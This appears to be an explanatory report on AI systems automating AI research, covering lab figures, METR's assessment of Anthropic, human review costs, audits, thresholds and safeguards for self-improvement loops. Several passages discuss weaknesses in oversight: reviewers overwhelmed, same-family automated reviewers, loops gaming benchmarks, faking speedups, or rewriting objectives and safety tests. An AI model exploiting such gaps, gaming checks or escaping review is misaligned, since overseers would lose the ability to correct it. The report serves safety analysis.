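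A reviewer who approves each change reads the change itself as well as its score. When an instruction to skip a security check spread through Roesner and Kohno's coding agents, it had no effect on ordinary task scores, but a person reading an agent's new instructions would have had a good chance of noticing it. If a loop produces 200 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to read carefully, reviewing them is a full-time job for more than eight people. Reviewers with less time may approve changes without really reading them, which leaves the loop almost unsupervised.

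Auditing a sample takes much less time than reviewing every change but catches fewer kinds of fault. Suppose an auditor reads a random 50 of every 1,000 promoted changes. If 10% of the changes share a fault, the auditor has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one change is bad, the chance is 5%. Audits also find faults late. If each version builds on the last and an audit follows every 100 promotions, a bad change will have about 50 others built on it, on average, by the time of the audit.

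If no one reviews the loop, people can influence it only by stopping it or through what they set up beforehand, such as the tests, the spending limit and the alarms. They may learn of a fault only from its consequences.

An operator can set different levels of automation for different kinds of changes. For example, a loop might promote changes to its search tool automatically while a person approves every change to its permissions.

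### How far the laboratories have gone

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because the tracing has gaps and because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

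In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity instead of quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

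Claude has also run research projects. In one, agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

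Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, without showing them what followed. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

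Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

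OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures something different: how often agents finish the tasks that researchers hand them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives these estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

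Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during those months, so part of the rise may come from better choices about what to hand over. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

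By October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, eleven times as much as before. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment. When asked about particular ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

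These figures measure how much of the improver's work the models do, not how many changes take effect without a person's approval. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude did nearly all the work of fixing a broken pipeline, from finding the fault to testing the repair, but then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it.

How carefully people make such decisions is less certain. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review had missed those bugs, so the automated reviewer is a useful addition, but it would have missed the rest. It also belongs to the same model family that wrote most of the new code, so it may overlook the same kinds of mistakes.

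Anthropic's staff now correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago, which the company regards as evidence that the code works. But interventions would also fall if people were watching less closely. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put a small team inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster and how much of the change was due to AI. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute,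 staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast that number had risen since October 2025 with its rise between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
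|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true factor near 1.3 or 3. It offered two explanations for the lower result when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

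The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The team had no comparable company working without the models to use as a control.

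Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster people must be working for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more training compute, so if compute grows as before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour $L$ and compute for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, then

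$$\text{rate of discovery}\propto\sqrt{L\,C}$$

If $C$ stays the same, making two to three times as many discoveries takes four to nine times as much labour. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

The agreement between those two numbers is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation depends on several rough assumptions and people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. But even if each person directed only five times as much work, reviewers would struggle to keep up, since people don't read or understand results five times as fast.

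#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

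Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most. Bot Mutiny mentions two further limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding, from the unredacted part, that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

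### Why faster research does not show a reliable loop

A laboratory that improves its benchmark scores twice as fast may be making twice as many real improvements, or it may have become better at finding changes that benchmarks reward. METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or a model can grade, and METR warns that the link to less clearly defined work is uncertain. Benchmarks are good evidence about well-specified tasks, but progress on those tasks can be much faster than progress on open-ended ones.

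Some of the laboratories' other measurements depend on model judges. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. If that judge prefers the style of newer models, part of the rise is measurement error. People could measure how large that part is by grading a sample of the sessions with knowledge of how the code later performed.

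Pace also doesn't show most of what makes a loop reliable, including what share of promotions were false, whether each safety constraint survived, and whether a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same start. A faster loop can make some of these problems worse. If the pace doubles, the small risk that each update poses to a safety constraint adds up twice as fast, and reviewers have half as long to notice that a constraint has been lost.

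Checking can fall behind an AI system's output. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Many of the proofs had formal versions that a computer could check. Most changes to an AI system have no comparable check, so a similar mistake could remain while later versions build on it.

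### Proposed conditions for going further

#### A threshold that triggers stronger safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which states what safeguards the company will apply as its models improve, includes a threshold for AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold only if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from more compute or other inputs.

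The dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed this line shows how hard such a rule is to apply. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speedup from AI, but of less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic later said in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

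METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the true value is above 2, so a usable threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Safeguards will probably come late if they apply only once the company has shown that the figure exceeds 2. Applying them as soon as the evidence makes 2 plausible will sometimes bring them in early, which takes time and money but is much easier to correct. Someone other than the company also needs to be able to challenge the number.

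Reaching a threshold for research ability triggers safeguards, but being below it is not evidence that a loop is safe. A weak system allowed to edit its own safety tests may be more dangerous than a strong one allowed only to make code run faster.

#### Human approval, and what it costs

Keeping people in the loop gets more expensive as everything else gets faster. Suppose that reviewing changes takes a share $r$ of the original development time and that AI makes the rest $k$ times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole process:

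$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{r+(1-r)/k}$$

If review takes 20% of the time and the rest becomes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 3.6 times as fast, and review then takes 71% of the time. However fast the models get, the whole process can never become more than five times as fast. Each improvement in the models therefore makes it more tempting to drop the reviewers.

An operator can reduce the amount of human review by requiring human approval only for changes whose harm would be hard to detect or undo. These include changes to the evaluator, the promotion rule, the safety tests, the permissions and the training objective. An automated reviewer can check the remaining changes and pass doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the loop can't control how its changes are classified.

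#### Outside audit

A company that benefits from crossing a threshold late should not be the only judge of whether it has crossed it. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports giving independent evaluators access like that of employees.

Audits have already had some effect. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report. In May it published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, a judgment it could make only because it had seen the private report.

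But companies accept the terms of these audits voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which companies could redact their own information and, until they approved its use, could leave without anyone announcing it. They could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. This would let someone outside the company see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

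#### The ability to stop

An operator can stop a loop safely only if the last good version still works, somebody has the authority to switch to it, and the business can do without the newer version for a while. Practising the switch in advance shows whether these conditions hold and gives an estimate of how long stopping takes. That estimate should help set the limit on how many changes the loop can make without a person reading them.

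Getting the whole industry to stop is much harder. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. The agreement would also have to state what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

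### When each developer's choice depends on the other's

A small game shows what verification can and cannot do. Two developers each decide whether to start a self-improvement loop that runs without human review. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the developer choosing the row:

| | The other waits | The other starts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Start | $x$ | 1 |

If both developers start their loops, they race and accept more risk, so each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both waited. The value $x$ of starting alone depends on how likely the developer thinks its loop is to go wrong.

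Suppose first that both developers are confident in their loops and $x$ is 4. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and each gets 1. Proof that the other is waiting doesn't help, because starting then yields 4 and waiting only 3. Verification can still work if it exposes a secret start quickly, since the other developer then starts too and most of the advantage disappears. A penalty larger than the advantage also works.

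Now suppose both developers think an unreviewed loop is dangerous, so $x$ is 2. A developer that knows the other is waiting will wait too. If it thinks the other will wait with probability $q$, waiting is worth $3q$ on average and starting is worth $2q+(1-q)=1+q$, so waiting is better when $q$ is more than one half. Verification helps directly in this case because it gives each developer a reason to believe the other is waiting.

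The two developers may also disagree about the danger. If one has an $x$ of 4 and the other an $x$ of 2, the confident one starts, and the cautious one then gets 1 by starting too and 0 by holding back. One overconfident developer is therefore enough to set off the race. This means that shared evidence about how loops fail can matter as much as a way of detecting those failures, and redactions that keep such evidence private do harm beyond the company that makes them.

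Real developers number more than two, choose repeatedly and can start partway, so the game doesn't predict what they will do.

### Three positions on what should happen now

In September 2026, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel 2026) called on governments to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He was repeating a request by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. Mowshowitz expects that fully automated improvement on the current schedule would probably kill everyone, and argues that governments could stop the laboratories or the laboratories could stop themselves.

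The best support for this view is that laboratories are moving fast while there is little evidence about whether systems stay safe through many automatic updates. The main difficulty is enforcement, because a limit that only careful developers obey may give the lead to careless ones. "Recursive self-improvement" also covers a wide range of activity, from a prompt that rewrites itself to a model that designs its successor, so a workable limit would have to specify which kinds of loop it covers.

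Others would continue under certain conditions. Anthropic thinks that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a pause by one company would mainly change which company is ahead. OpenAI has said that empirical safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as self-improving systems get closer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

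These companies can gather evidence that nobody else can, and an outright halt would end some of that work. But they also profit from continuing. A condition such as "if others verifiably do the same" has no effect until somebody builds a way to verify it, and meanwhile the companies' research is getting faster.

A third group expects human institutions to set the pace whatever happens in the laboratories. Anthropic makes part of this argument too. More intelligence can't reveal a drug's effects over decades of use until those decades have passed, and it can't bring forward an election. Organisations also have to change before they can use what AI offers them.

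This is a strong argument about how soon most people will feel the effects of AI, but a weaker reason to expect a slow loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Human review is one of the slowest institutions left within a laboratory, and the company can remove it at any time.

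### Two loops and two different decisions

Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* which configurations of self-improvement need stronger safeguards than routine AI development. The answer depends on what a loop may change and how soon anyone would notice a mistake, as two loops in the same laboratory illustrate.

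Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The rewritten code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the original code was, but the models can be compared fairly because the task stayed the same.

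The other loop rewrites the training objective, which determines what behaviour training rewards. It might, for example, give the next model more credit for finishing tasks and less for asking permission.

| | Faster training code | New training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a change worked | A timer and correctness checks | The behaviour of a newly trained model in many situations |
| Effect on the definition of success | None, if the checks stay fixed | The definition itself changes |
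| When a fault would probably appear | During the checks or the next training run | Possibly not until the model is in use |
| How to undo it | Restore the old code and repeat any affected training | Discard the model and trace whatever learned from its output |
| Cost of testing one change | Usually small | Several training runs |

The speed-tuning loop is a reasonable candidate for automatic promotion with human audits. The operator would fix the correctness checks and keep some of their inputs hidden from the improver. The operator would also compare complete training runs occasionally, because a small loss of numerical precision might pass a short check and cause trouble later. A person would read a random sample of the changes and every unusually large speedup, which often means the code is skipping part of the work.

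Before letting changes through without human review, the operator could approve every change by hand for a while and record how often reviewers find a fault that the automatic checks missed. If reviewers find none in 300 changes, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of missed faults is below 1%, provided that reviewers would have recognised the faults and that later changes resemble the first 300. At 20 changes a day, this takes 15 days.

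Building the same record for the second loop is impractical because 300 changes would require training at least 300 new models, and reviewers might not recognise a bad objective from a model's behaviour in tests. People should therefore approve each change to the objective. The loop can still propose objectives and train small, isolated models on them. Before approving an objective for a model that others will use, reviewers would want results from several training runs, scores under both the old and new objectives, and safety tests in kinds of situations that are new to the improver.

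The operator has to keep the two loops strictly separate. The training objective is usually a few lines of the same code that the first loop is meant to speed up. Unless the operator locks those lines, an automatic change meant to save time could also change what the model is trained to do.
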